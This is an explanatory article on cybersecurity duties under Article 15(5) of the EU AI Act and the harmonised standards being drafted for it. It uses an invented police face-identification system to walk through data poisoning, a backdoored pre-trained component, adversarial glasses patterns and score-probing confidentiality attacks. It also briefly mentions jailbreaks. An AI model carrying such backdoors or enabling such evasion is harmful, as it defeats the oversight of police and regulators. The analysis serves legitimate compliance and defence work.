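# Article 15 of the EU AI Act and harmonised standards for resisting attacks on AI systems

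## High-risk AI systems, attacks on machine learning and European standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk their use carries. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph covers attacks specific to machine learning, such as corrupting the data a system learns from or crafting an input that causes it to make a mistake.

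The Act does not specify how much resistance to such attacks is enough or how to test for it. Those details belong in a technical standard, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting as prEN 18282. If the European Commission publishes the finished standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU, authorities will presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal duties it covers. The central question is how far research on attacks and defences can justify that presumption.

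### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases. Most other systems pose little or no risk, and the Act either leaves them unregulated or requires only transparency. High-risk systems fall between these two groups, and companies may sell them only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

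Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make an AI system high-risk in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are narrower than these headings suggest. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers software that scores a person's creditworthiness, but not software that detects financial fraud. It also covers systems that pick a face out of a crowd, but excludes those that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Even a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, though its provider must document that assessment before selling it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical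 examples to help with classification.

The other way an AI system can be high-risk is through product law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires conformity assessment by an independent body. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, recently narrowed this second route. A feature that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer qualifies as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also moved machinery out of the part of Annex I to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until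 machinery has its own AI standards, a machine's AI system that follows the AI Act's cited standards will also benefit from a presumption of conformity under the machinery rules. The cybersecurity standard that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the Act could therefore have legal effect for machinery too.

### Who is responsible, and from when

The provider of an AI system must make it comply with Article 15. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider as the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for private use. A police force that buys a finished product is therefore a deployer. If it commissions a system and runs it under its own name, it becomes the provider and takes on heavier obligations.

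Few providers build every part of an AI system themselves. Article 25 of the Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, requires a provider and the supplier of a model, tool or component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. However, the duty does not bind those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so a provider who downloads a small open-source vision model may have nobody to ask how it was trained.

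None of these duties applies yet. Under the original Act they would have reached Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the Parliament and the Council postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I. The amending regulation bears the date 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. (The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable, gives 29 May 2026 for its adoption. The regulation's own footnotes date the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.)

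The Act's requirements apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only once their design changes significantly. A system qualifies if the first unit of its type and model was on the market before that date, so a provider may continue selling identical units afterwards without a new assessment. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

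### What the law leaves to standards bodies

EU product law states in general terms the results a product must achieve, called essential requirements, and standards bodies then write the technical detail. The EU recognises three such bodies: CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation), CENELEC (its counterpart for electrotechnical matters) and ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and in May 2023 the Commission asked them to write the standards for high-risk systems.

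JTC 21's drafters come from industry, academia and civil society, and they join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission's published FAQ says that its officials attend meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft. The Commission's request covers ten areas and treats cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness as separate ones, although Article 15 deals with all three together. The European bodies prefer to build on existing international standards, but these can fit poorly. For example, the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

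Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and decides whether to cite it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal. Only a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity, the rebuttable legal assumption that a system following the standard meets the requirements which that standard covers. In practice, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it falls short.

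So far the Commission has cited only one standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026. It announced the citation on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers a provider's quality management system, or how the organisation runs its work, while the similarly numbered draft prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. The other standards, including prEN 18282, were still in development in October 2026, after CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, according to the European Parliament.

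### How a model learns, and where attacks enter

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software sets these by running the model on examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the parameters settle, and the developer usually freezes them. The model is then used to compute outputs for inputs it has not seen before.

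Developers often start from a pre-trained component, a model that someone else has trained on a large, general dataset, and continue training it on their own, more specialised examples. This saves money and usually gives better results, but part of what the finished model has learned then comes from data and computers outside the developer's control.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page names four kinds of attack, and each has its own point of entry into this process.

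| Attack | Where it enters | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Manipulates training data so that the resulting model misbehaves |
| Model poisoning | Pre-trained component | Tampers with a pre-trained component that a developer then uses to build the system |
| Adversarial example, or model evasion | Input | Designs an input to make the model err |
| Confidentiality attack | Output | Extracts or infers training data, model parameters or other protected information |

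Article 15(5) also mentions "model flaws", a catch-all for weaknesses in the model itself.

Data and model poisoning usually happen before a system is sold, so the provider may run its final tests on a model that an attacker has already altered. Adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks come after the deployer has the system, and the attacker can use a method that did not exist when the provider tested it.

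### An invented face-identification system

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a police force a remote face-identification system with a watchlist of 5,000 people. The company trained the system's model on 1,000,000 images, starting from a pre-trained component from another company.

The model is trained to turn photographs of faces into lists of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. When an officer submits a frame from a security camera, the system computes a list for each face in it and compares that list with those of all 5,000 people on the watchlist. It reports a match only if the similarity to the closest entry is above a threshold that a person has chosen.

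Such a system falls under the first point of Annex III, which covers remote biometric identification. This means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. The invented system is legal because it works on recorded footage; the Act bans live identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, with narrow exceptions. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page includes a close real-world parallel among its high-risk examples, a system that identifies a burglary suspect from a security camera's image. Software that only groups the faces in footage from one crime scene, without matching them to an outside database, is not high-risk under this point, and neither is a camera at a stadium entrance that checks people who step up to it.

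Article 15 applies from the first day if the company first sells the system after 2 December 2027. If it sold the first unit earlier and has not significantly changed the design, the company and the police have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which the Act currently provides for notified bodies, the independent assessors that member states designate to check products before sale.

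An attacker could go after this system in each of the four ways.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds 100 doctored photographs to the 1,000,000 training images (0.01 per cent of the total). The photographs show many different people wearing the same unusual glasses, all labelled with the same name. Training makes the model represent pictures with the same label by similar numbers, so the attacker hopes that the model will learn to treat the glasses as the identity. A wanted person wearing such glasses would then no longer match their own entry on the watchlist. The system would still work as well as before on ordinary photographs, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

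In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the supplier's servers rather than tampering with the company's images. They alter the parameters of the pre-trained component so that it reacts to a particular printed symbol, and the company downloads the altered version. The company would not find the problem even if it inspected all 1,000,000 of its images. The attack can still fail, because the company trains the component further, which may remove the hidden reaction.

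An adversarial example requires neither access to the training process nor any change to the model. A person on the watchlist can use a copy of the model, or a similar one, to compute a coloured pattern for the frame of a pair of glasses. The pattern shifts the numbers for their face far enough from their watchlist entry that the match falls below the threshold. The same technique can also make a stranger match somebody on the list, so the police may stop the wrong person.

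A contractor with an ordinary login could carry out the confidentiality attack by submitting photographs of acquaintances and reading the similarity scores. An unusually high score suggests that the person is on the watchlist, which the police would want to keep secret. With more queries, the contractor might work out whether a certain photograph was among the training images, or collect enough answers to train a rough copy of the model. The watchlist is not training data, so a defence that protects only the 1,000,000 training images would leave the 5,000 names exposed.

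## What Article 15(5) requires, clause by clause

Article 15(5) has three sentences. The first describes the attackers a high-risk AI system must withstand, the second sets how strong its protection must be, and the third lists particular attacks it must address. Articles 15(1) and 15(4) affect how to read these sentences. Article 15(1) sets the general duty to reach an "appropriate level" and requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(4) deals with unintended errors and faults.

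This wording has not changed since 2024. The European Union's Digital Omnibus amended dozens of other provisions in July 2026, but not Articles 8, 9 or 15. It also added Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where Annex I systems can skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 because product law already protects people at least as well. Medical-device law might then govern part of a medical device's cybersecurity instead. The invented face-identification system falls under Annex III, so Article 2(13) does not exempt it.

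### Who counts as an unauthorised third party

The first sentence requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Taken alone, it would miss some attacks completely. The contractor who submits photographs of acquaintances to find out who is on the watchlist alters nothing, since the system does exactly what its designers built it to do. The third sentence fills this gap by naming confidentiality attacks. So does recital 76, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* page prints beside the article: it adds attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". (Recitals explain the reasons for a law's articles and are not strictly binding.)

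Article 15 does not define "unauthorised third parties", and the recitals make the term less clear. Recital 77 repeats "unauthorised", but recital 76 uses "malicious", which covers a different set of people. A wanted person who walks past a camera in patterned glasses to avoid being recognised is clearly a third party. It is less clear whether the term covers a police officer with a valid login who doctors a photograph so that an innocent person matches the watchlist, since the officer is malicious but authorised to use the system. Conversely, a researcher who probes the system without permission in order to report its weaknesses is unauthorised but not malicious.

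On a narrow reading, the officer belongs to the deployer and so is not a third party. The Digital Omnibus gives this reading some support. When the Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, they required safeguards that take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which, according to the recitals, includes users getting round the safeguards. Article 15(5) does not mention such misuse. But the lawmakers wrote the two provisions two years apart and for different purposes, so I would not rely much on this difference.

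On a broad reading, Article 15(5) covers people who have permission to use a system but not to manipulate it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 15 as covering "users or third parties" who deliberately try to bypass a system's safeguards. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), which compares the Act's wording with machine-learning research, places jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to ignore its safety rules, and the person who types it is usually an ordinary user. The third sentence of Article 15(5) also supports the broad reading, because it lists attacks without mentioning who carries them out.

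The broad reading seems better, because a narrow one would let a provider ignore most of the people who are in a position to attack a language-model system. No court has ruled on the question, since the duty does not apply yet, and a provider who plans only for outsiders takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

### How much protection is appropriate

The second sentence requires technical solutions for cybersecurity to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Articles 8 and 9 partly clarify what this means. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires a risk management system, in which the provider identifies risks, adopts measures against them, judges whether the remaining (residual) risk is acceptable, and repeats these steps as things change.

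Nolte and colleagues infer from these articles that the Act does not expect full resistance to every attack. They argue that this would be technically impossible, because nobody can anticipate every attack, and a defence against a known attack may fail once attackers adapt to it. They also point out that the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Stealing a copy of the face-identification model costs the company money, but on this view the theft matters under Article 15 only if it creates such a risk, for instance because the thief uses the copy to design glasses that defeat the system.

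For the invented system, the provider would start from the purpose of finding wanted people in recorded footage. The circumstances are unfavourable because people on a watchlist have a strong motive to avoid a match and can wear what they like in public. A missed match may leave a dangerous person at large, and a false one may lead the police to stop somebody innocent. The provider would then choose among known defences, test the system and decide whether the attacks that still succeed are acceptable.

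The law sets no numerical values at any point in this procedure. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for Article 15 that also leaves these values to the provider. Its questions include which quantitative indicators the provider considered for cybersecurity and which thresholds on them show an appropriate level, so the provider in effect chooses both the indicators and the thresholds.

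A system can also have state-of-the-art defences and still pose an unacceptable risk. Suppose the best published defence still lets patterned glasses defeat the system in 30 of 100 attempts. A company that uses this defence has matched the state of the art. But if 30 in 100 is an unacceptable risk for a police tool, the company has not satisfied Article 9, and it should restrict what the system is for or not sell it. Providers therefore have an incentive to treat whatever the best defence achieves as acceptable, and a standard that required only state-of-the-art defences would make that easy.

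### Why the duty on accidental errors looks stricter

Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whereas Article 15(5) requires them only to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that Article 15(4) sets the stricter standard. They suggest that a slightly lower duty of care for attacks is justified because providers can mostly control accidental errors but have less control over attacks by outsiders.

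This is plausible as a general account, though the cases do not divide very neatly by how much control the provider has. A provider has a good deal of control over data poisoning, because it decides where its training images come from and who may edit them, but little over fog or a police force's choice to buy a different camera. "As resilient as possible" might also be an admission that perfect resilience is out of reach.

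*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes the draft Act as it then stood, which required systems to be "resilient as regards errors, faults or inconsistencies", without the qualifier "as possible". Lawmakers therefore added the qualifier later, which shows that they considered it, but the drafting history does not settle what they wanted it to do.

In practice, the difference between "as resilient as possible" and "appropriate" may be small. Nolte and colleagues accept that Articles 8 and 9 also apply to robustness, and that providers must therefore weigh it against the Act's other requirements and may leave an acceptable residual risk.

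### The named attacks and the words "where appropriate"

The third sentence turns to weaknesses specific to AI. Technical solutions for these must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. (The meaning of "model flaws" is disputed.)

The Act does not explain how the five verbs differ. In the face-identification example, preventing the attack with 100 doctored photographs might mean accepting images only from sources the company has checked, and detecting it might mean searching for labels whose photographs show many different faces. The company might respond by withdrawing the affected model, and resolve the problem by deleting the doctored photographs and training again. Controlling for the attack could mean limiting the harm from undetected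 poisoning, for instance by having an officer review footage in which the system reports no match. A provider that only filters its training data does very little beyond prevention.

"Where appropriate" allows a provider to omit some measures. For example, a system that uses no pre-trained component needs no defence against a poisoned one. But Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must at least assess each listed point of entry and decide whether measures there are appropriate. They also read the list as open-ended, because Article 15(5) uses the words "shall include" to introduce the measures. On that reading, the duty can cover an attack that researchers discover after 2024 and that the Act does not name.

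Such a case requires a way to tell whether a vulnerability is specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose a substitution test in which one imagines replacing the AI model with a non-AI program, meaning one that follows rules written by human experts and infers nothing from data. If the vulnerability disappears, it was AI-specific.

In the face-identification system, the substitute would be a program that measures features such as the distance between the eyes and compares them with the watchlist according to hand-written rules. The results are mixed:

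| Vulnerability | After the substitution | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored photographs among the training images | Gone, because the program has no training data | AI-specific |
| Queries that reveal whether a photograph was in the training data | Gone, for the same reason | AI-specific |
| Similarity scores that reveal who is on the watchlist | Still there, because a high score still gives the person away | Not AI-specific |
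| Glasses that prevent a match | Depends on the description of the vulnerability | Unclear |
| A tampered component from the supplier | Depends on the description of the vulnerability | Unclear |

A pattern on the glasses computed against the trained model would probably do nothing to the hand-written program, but thick frames that hide the corners of the eyes might defeat it. Whether the substitution removes the vulnerability therefore depends on whether the vulnerability is the model's reaction to a certain pattern or people's ability to dress so as to avoid a match. An intruder on the supplier's servers could tamper with either kind of software, although engineers would be more likely to find the change in rules they can read than in millions of parameters.

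The watchlist result is also awkward, because the contractor's queries would ordinarily count as a confidentiality attack. If the weakness is not AI-specific, the third sentence does not cover it. The first sentence does not cover it either, because the contractor alters nothing. The company still has to address it, but only under the general duties to reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity and choose appropriate solutions.

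The test therefore works well for attacks on training and less well for attacks on inputs and outputs. Using it to exclude an attack that Article 15(5) names would be a mistake. It is better used for attacks that the list leaves out. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards to define the terms and set a process for identifying such vulnerabilities.

### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

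Under the Act, the difference between robustness and cybersecurity is intention. Suppose the face-identification system fails to match a man on the watchlist because of his glasses. This is a robustness problem under Article 15(4) if he happened to buy glasses that confuse the model, and a cybersecurity problem under Article 15(5) if he chose them to confuse it. The model makes the same mistake either way, so a test engineer could not tell the two cases apart from the footage.

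Machine-learning researchers call a model's resistance to deliberate manipulation "adversarial robustness" and its resistance to noise or changed conditions "non-adversarial robustness". Nolte and colleagues match the first to the Act's "cybersecurity" and the second to its "robustness". An engineer's robustness report may therefore contain the evidence that a lawyer needs for the cybersecurity file.

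Nolte and colleagues trace the confusion to the ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group published in 2019, which put resistance to attacks under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI still grouped it with robustness and accuracy. The draft Act of 2021 moved it to cybersecurity, but recital 27 of the final Act, which refers back to the guidelines, keeps the older usage. Authors still differ. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for example, discusses resistance to manipulation under technical robustness.

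The boundary between the two duties matters because they are worded differently and the Commission requested separate standards for them. If the drafters of each standard assume the other will cover a hazard, it could be left out of both.

The AI Act also uses "cybersecurity" more narrowly than the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which covers the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other people affected by cyber threats. Those threats can include accidents, so a power failure that corrupts the watchlist database would be a cybersecurity issue under the 2019 law but a robustness issue under the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues expect this to cause trouble because the AI Act allows some certificates under the older law to count towards Article 15, so the two definitions have to be compatible.

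### Systems, lifecycles and organisations

Article 15 applies to AI systems, while most research on attacks and defences studies models. The face-identification system includes a model, cameras, a watchlist database, a network, software that crops faces from each frame, a threshold and a screen for the officer. The system may be adequate even with a weak model if other components catch the model's mistakes, but a strong model does not secure a system that anybody can log into.

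The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, raised this concern in a 2023 report on AI cybersecurity under the proposed Act. Nolte and colleagues draw on that report for their list of components. They conclude that providers should assess each component separately and then combine the results into a judgement on the whole system.

Combining them is difficult. Suppose patterned glasses defeat the model in 20 of 100 attempts, and the company adds a detector that flags half of all such patterns. If the two failures are independent, 10 of 100 attempts will succeed. But an attacker who knows about the detector can look for patterns that defeat both, and the number may rise back towards 20. Assessing the model and the detector separately would not show this. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions can depend on one another and suggest a formal description of how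 to evaluate an entire system.

The Act requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but it defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Elsewhere it uses "lifetime", which may or may not mean the same as "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure stability by the variance of a metric over time, so low variance could count as consistent performance. A system that performs equally badly every month would also have low variance, so a system needs an appropriate level of performance as well as consistency.

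Performance against attacks can also change while the system stays the same. A face-identification model might resist 90 per cent of known attacks when the provider sells it and 40 per cent a year later, after somebody publishes a better method. If "consistently" applies to resistance against current attacks, the provider has to keep testing and perhaps retraining. If it applies only to attacks known at the time of sale, an unchanged model would stay compliant. The first reading fits better with Article 9, which makes risk management a continuous process.

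The last of these gaps is that Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, whereas Article 15(4) requires "technical and organisational measures" for robustness, which also cover people and procedures. Other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the NIS 2 Directive on network security, require both kinds of security measures. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether the omission excuses providers from taking organisational measures, but think it matters less because Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions.

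That is only a partial answer. The police can control who has a login and train officers to double-check matches, but they cannot decide who was allowed to edit 1,000,000 training images or how carefully the company checked its supplier, because those decisions came before the sale. It is also hard to see how a provider could "respond to" or "resolve" an attack without assigning somebody to do it. The quality management system that the Act separately requires may cover some of this, and recital 76 refers broadly to "suitable measures, such as security controls", which need not be technical.

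### Guidelines and benchmarks

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could make these duties more definite. The European Union's Digital Omnibus kept this requirement but set no deadline for it. It did set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on combining the Act with product law.

In January 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) page announced that guidance on complying with the high-risk requirements would be developed during the year. In May, the Commission published *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which covers only classification. It says that guidelines on the requirements will follow, but the Commission does not appear to have issued them by early December 2026. Even once issued, they are unlikely to settle the disputed points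 conclusively. The classification draft is not binding and leaves authoritative interpretation of the Act to the Court of Justice.

The other instrument is benchmarks. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which is a weak duty. The paragraph names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, which is covered only if it falls under "any other relevant performance metrics", as Nolte and colleagues assume it does. Academics have built tools such as *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which links the Act's requirements to existing tests for language models, but these have no official status. The November 2026 checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* still has providers check whether any EU-approved benchmarks exist and whether their design could accommodate new ones, which suggests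 that there was no established set.

An agreed method of measurement would be important because researchers usually measure robustness as the loss of accuracy between ordinary and manipulated inputs, and the size of that loss depends on the metric. Suppose the company tests its system on 1,000 faces, of which 100 belong to people on the watchlist. The system matches 96 of the 100 under ordinary conditions and 60 when they wear patterned glasses, and it correctly ignores all 900 strangers both times. Accuracy falls by 36 percentage points on the watchlist faces (from 96 to 60 per cent), but by only 3.6 points on all 1,000 faces (from 99.6 to 96 per cent). Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", which means choosing whichever metric makes a system look best, and Article 15(3) lets the provider choose the accuracy metric as long as the instructions declare it.

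For now, a common measure therefore depends mainly on harmonised standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found the Act's robustness provisions insufficiently specified and reported major uncertainty about how detailed the standards would be.

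## How a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity

Article 40 of the AI Act grants the presumption of conformity only to the extent that a cited standard covers the Act's requirements. A provider may also follow just part of a standard. For example, it could rely on the clauses about data poisoning and prove its system's resistance to other attacks in its own way.

### From request to citation

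The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets the procedure for harmonised standards on every kind of product. The Commission sends a European standards body a request that specifies the standard's required content and deadline, and the body has one month to accept or refuse. Experts then write the text. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies can decide whether to adopt it, so a company whose engineers helped draft a standard has no vote.

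Under the regulation's definition, a text becomes a "harmonised standard" once a European standardisation body adopts it at the Commission's request. CEN can then publish it for companies to buy and follow, but publication by CEN has no effect under Article 40. Following every clause may make a provider's system safer, but it gives no presumption of conformity until the standard is cited in the Official Journal of the European Union.

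Before citing a standard, the Commission works with the standards bodies to assess whether it complies with the request. The Commission also decides whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, and if so must cite it "without delay". The Commission's checklist for this stage, *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), states that references are "not automatically published".

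The Commission can take a long time to cite a standard, even one that meets the legal requirements. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) cited two toy-safety standards whose amended texts date from 2024, having found that they satisfied the law. The presumption starts only on the day of citation, so the amended texts gave manufacturers no presumption for most of 2025. If CEN published the AI cybersecurity standard in mid-2027 and the Commission cited it in 2028, the company in the face-identification example would have no presumption of conformity with Article 15 on 2 December 2027, when its duties begin.

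A standard's content also limits the presumption it can support. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption, and that requirements should be precise enough to verify. According to the brief, however, standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds, or a way of measuring robustness, for every high-risk system, and should instead set criteria for the provider's choices. Two providers could then follow the same standard and both benefit from the presumption, even if their systems resist attacks to quite different degrees.

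### What Annex ZA covers

According to the European Commission, each harmonised standard it cites under the AI Act will have an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. In CEN standards this is usually Annex ZA. It is the first place to look for which requirements a standard covers, and therefore which ones authorities have to presume are met by a system that follows the standard.

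The table below imagines such an annex for an invented standard on attacks, with the consequences for the face-identification company.

| Part of Article 15(5) | Clause of the invented standard | What remains for the company to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Clause 6, all training data | Nothing further, if it follows the clause |
| Model poisoning | Clause 7, components bought under a written contract | That a component downloaded under an open-source licence is safe |
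| Adversarial examples | Clause 8, patterns that people wear to avoid a match | That a pattern cannot make a stranger match the watchlist |
| Confidentiality attacks | Clause 9, training data and model parameters | That similarity scores do not reveal who is on the watchlist |

The company could follow all four clauses and still have no presumption that covers the contractor's queries about the watchlist.

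An actual annex might be much less detailed. If it matched the whole of Article 15(5) to clauses 6 to 9, the company could argue that the presumption covers the whole paragraph, including attacks that no clause addresses. The wording of Article 40 weighs against this argument, because it limits the presumption to what the standard covers, and an entry in a table cannot add a missing test. But an authority would still have to win the dispute, which a more detailed annex would prevent. This matters for attacks that researchers discover after the standard is finished, since Article 15(5) may cover them even though the clauses do not.

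### What an authority has to show

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. The leading case on the effects of harmonised standards is *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a dispute between an Irish builder and its supplier of rock aggregate. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepted that a manufacturer may prove compliance with the essential requirements by other means. A provider with a better method than the standard's can therefore use that method, but has to justify it.

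When a provider does follow a cited standard, the presumption changes what each side has to prove. Suppose clause 8 of the invented standard requires 200 trials with people wearing glasses whose patterns were designed by two named methods, and allows the wearer to escape a match in at most 20 trials. The company runs the trials and records 12 escapes.

An authority that doubts the system could check whether the company followed the clause. If the company ran only 50 trials, it has no presumption to rely on. If it did follow the clause, the authority needs evidence that the system still fails Article 15. The authority might repeat the trials with a newer method and find that 120 of 200 people escape a match. That would be strong evidence, but collecting it takes volunteers, equipment and access to the system. An authority without these may be unable to act against the system even if its doubts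 are well founded.

A member state also cannot easily solve this with a general rule. In *James Elliott*, the CJEU recalled its 2014 ruling against Germany, which had imposed extra requirements on construction products that harmonised standards already covered. By the same reasoning, a member state could not require every face-identification system to pass the newer trials before sale. This is an argument by analogy, because both rulings applied an old directive on construction products, but the AI Act's presumption works in much the same way.

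The presumption of conformity does not extend to private disputes. In answer to the Irish Supreme Court, the CJEU held that a national court need not presume that aggregate made to the standard was of merchantable quality, because the presumption of conformity serves only to let products circulate freely in the EU. The standard's test methods did not bind the national court in the contract dispute either. So if patterned glasses regularly defeated the face-identification system, the police force might win a claim under national sales law even though the company had followed a cited standard.

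### When a biometric system needs an outside assessor

For biometric systems, a cited standard can also remove the need for an independent assessment before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the Digital Omnibus replaced Article 43(3), on regulated products, but left Article 43(1), on biometrics, unchanged.

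Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied harmonised standards can choose between two procedures. In internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system, documentation and design process. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it.

The provider loses this choice and must use Annex VII if:

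- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available (these are technical rules that the Commission can adopt as a substitute);
- common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them;
- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

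These conditions refer to all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The face-identification company therefore seems to need cited standards for every requirement, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. If the Commission had cited all of them except the cybersecurity standard by December 2027, the company would probably still need an outside assessment. It is less clear whether that assessment would cover the whole system, because restrictions are the only case in which Article 43(1) limits the assessor to one part.

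Since the company's customer is a police force, the assessor would be the market surveillance authority rather than a commercial notified body of the company's choosing. This authority supervises AI systems already on sale, and it also assesses systems meant for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities. An authority that has approved a system before sale may be reluctant to find fault with it later, but it will know the system far better than one that first sees it after a complaint.

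The choice of procedure also affects what happens when somebody publishes a new attack. A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and extending it requires a new assessment. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. Internal control produces no certificate, so there is no expiry date to force a new assessment. The provider must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification of the system, but the publication of a new attack does not count as one.

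Providers of other Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, use internal control whether or not they follow a standard. For them, a cited cybersecurity standard changes only the burden of proof. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these systems by delegated act.

Products covered by the laws listed in Annex I follow the conformity assessment procedure in those laws. Some of these laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards. For a product that contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) keeps this option open only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of Articles 8 to 15. Without a cybersecurity standard, manufacturers could therefore need an outside assessor, as with biometrics.

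### The restrictions on the radio-equipment standards

The European Commission can cite a standard and still refuse a presumption of conformity for parts of it. It did this for EN 18031, a set of three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025). Part 1 covers equipment connected to the internet. Part 2 covers equipment that processes data, including toys, childcare products and wearable devices, and Part 3 covers equipment that handles virtual money or monetary value. CEN and CENELEC wrote the standards to support cybersecurity requirements in the Radio Equipment Directive.

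| Restriction | Applies to | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sections named "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption | All three parts | They justify measures and give examples, but set no specifications |
| There is no presumption if the user is allowed not to set and use a password | All three parts | This option leaves the authentication risks without a proper answer |
| There is no presumption if the product does not ensure access control by a parent or guardian | Part 2, for toys and childcare equipment | Manufacturers may choose among several kinds of access control, and some might be incompatible with parental control |
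| The assessment criteria for secure updates give no presumption | Part 3 | The criteria accept digital signatures, secure communication, access control or other methods, and none of these is sufficient alone for financial assets |

The Commission also objected to the guidance sections because they refer to documents from national standards organisations. Harmonised standards should generally not make such documents part of their requirements.

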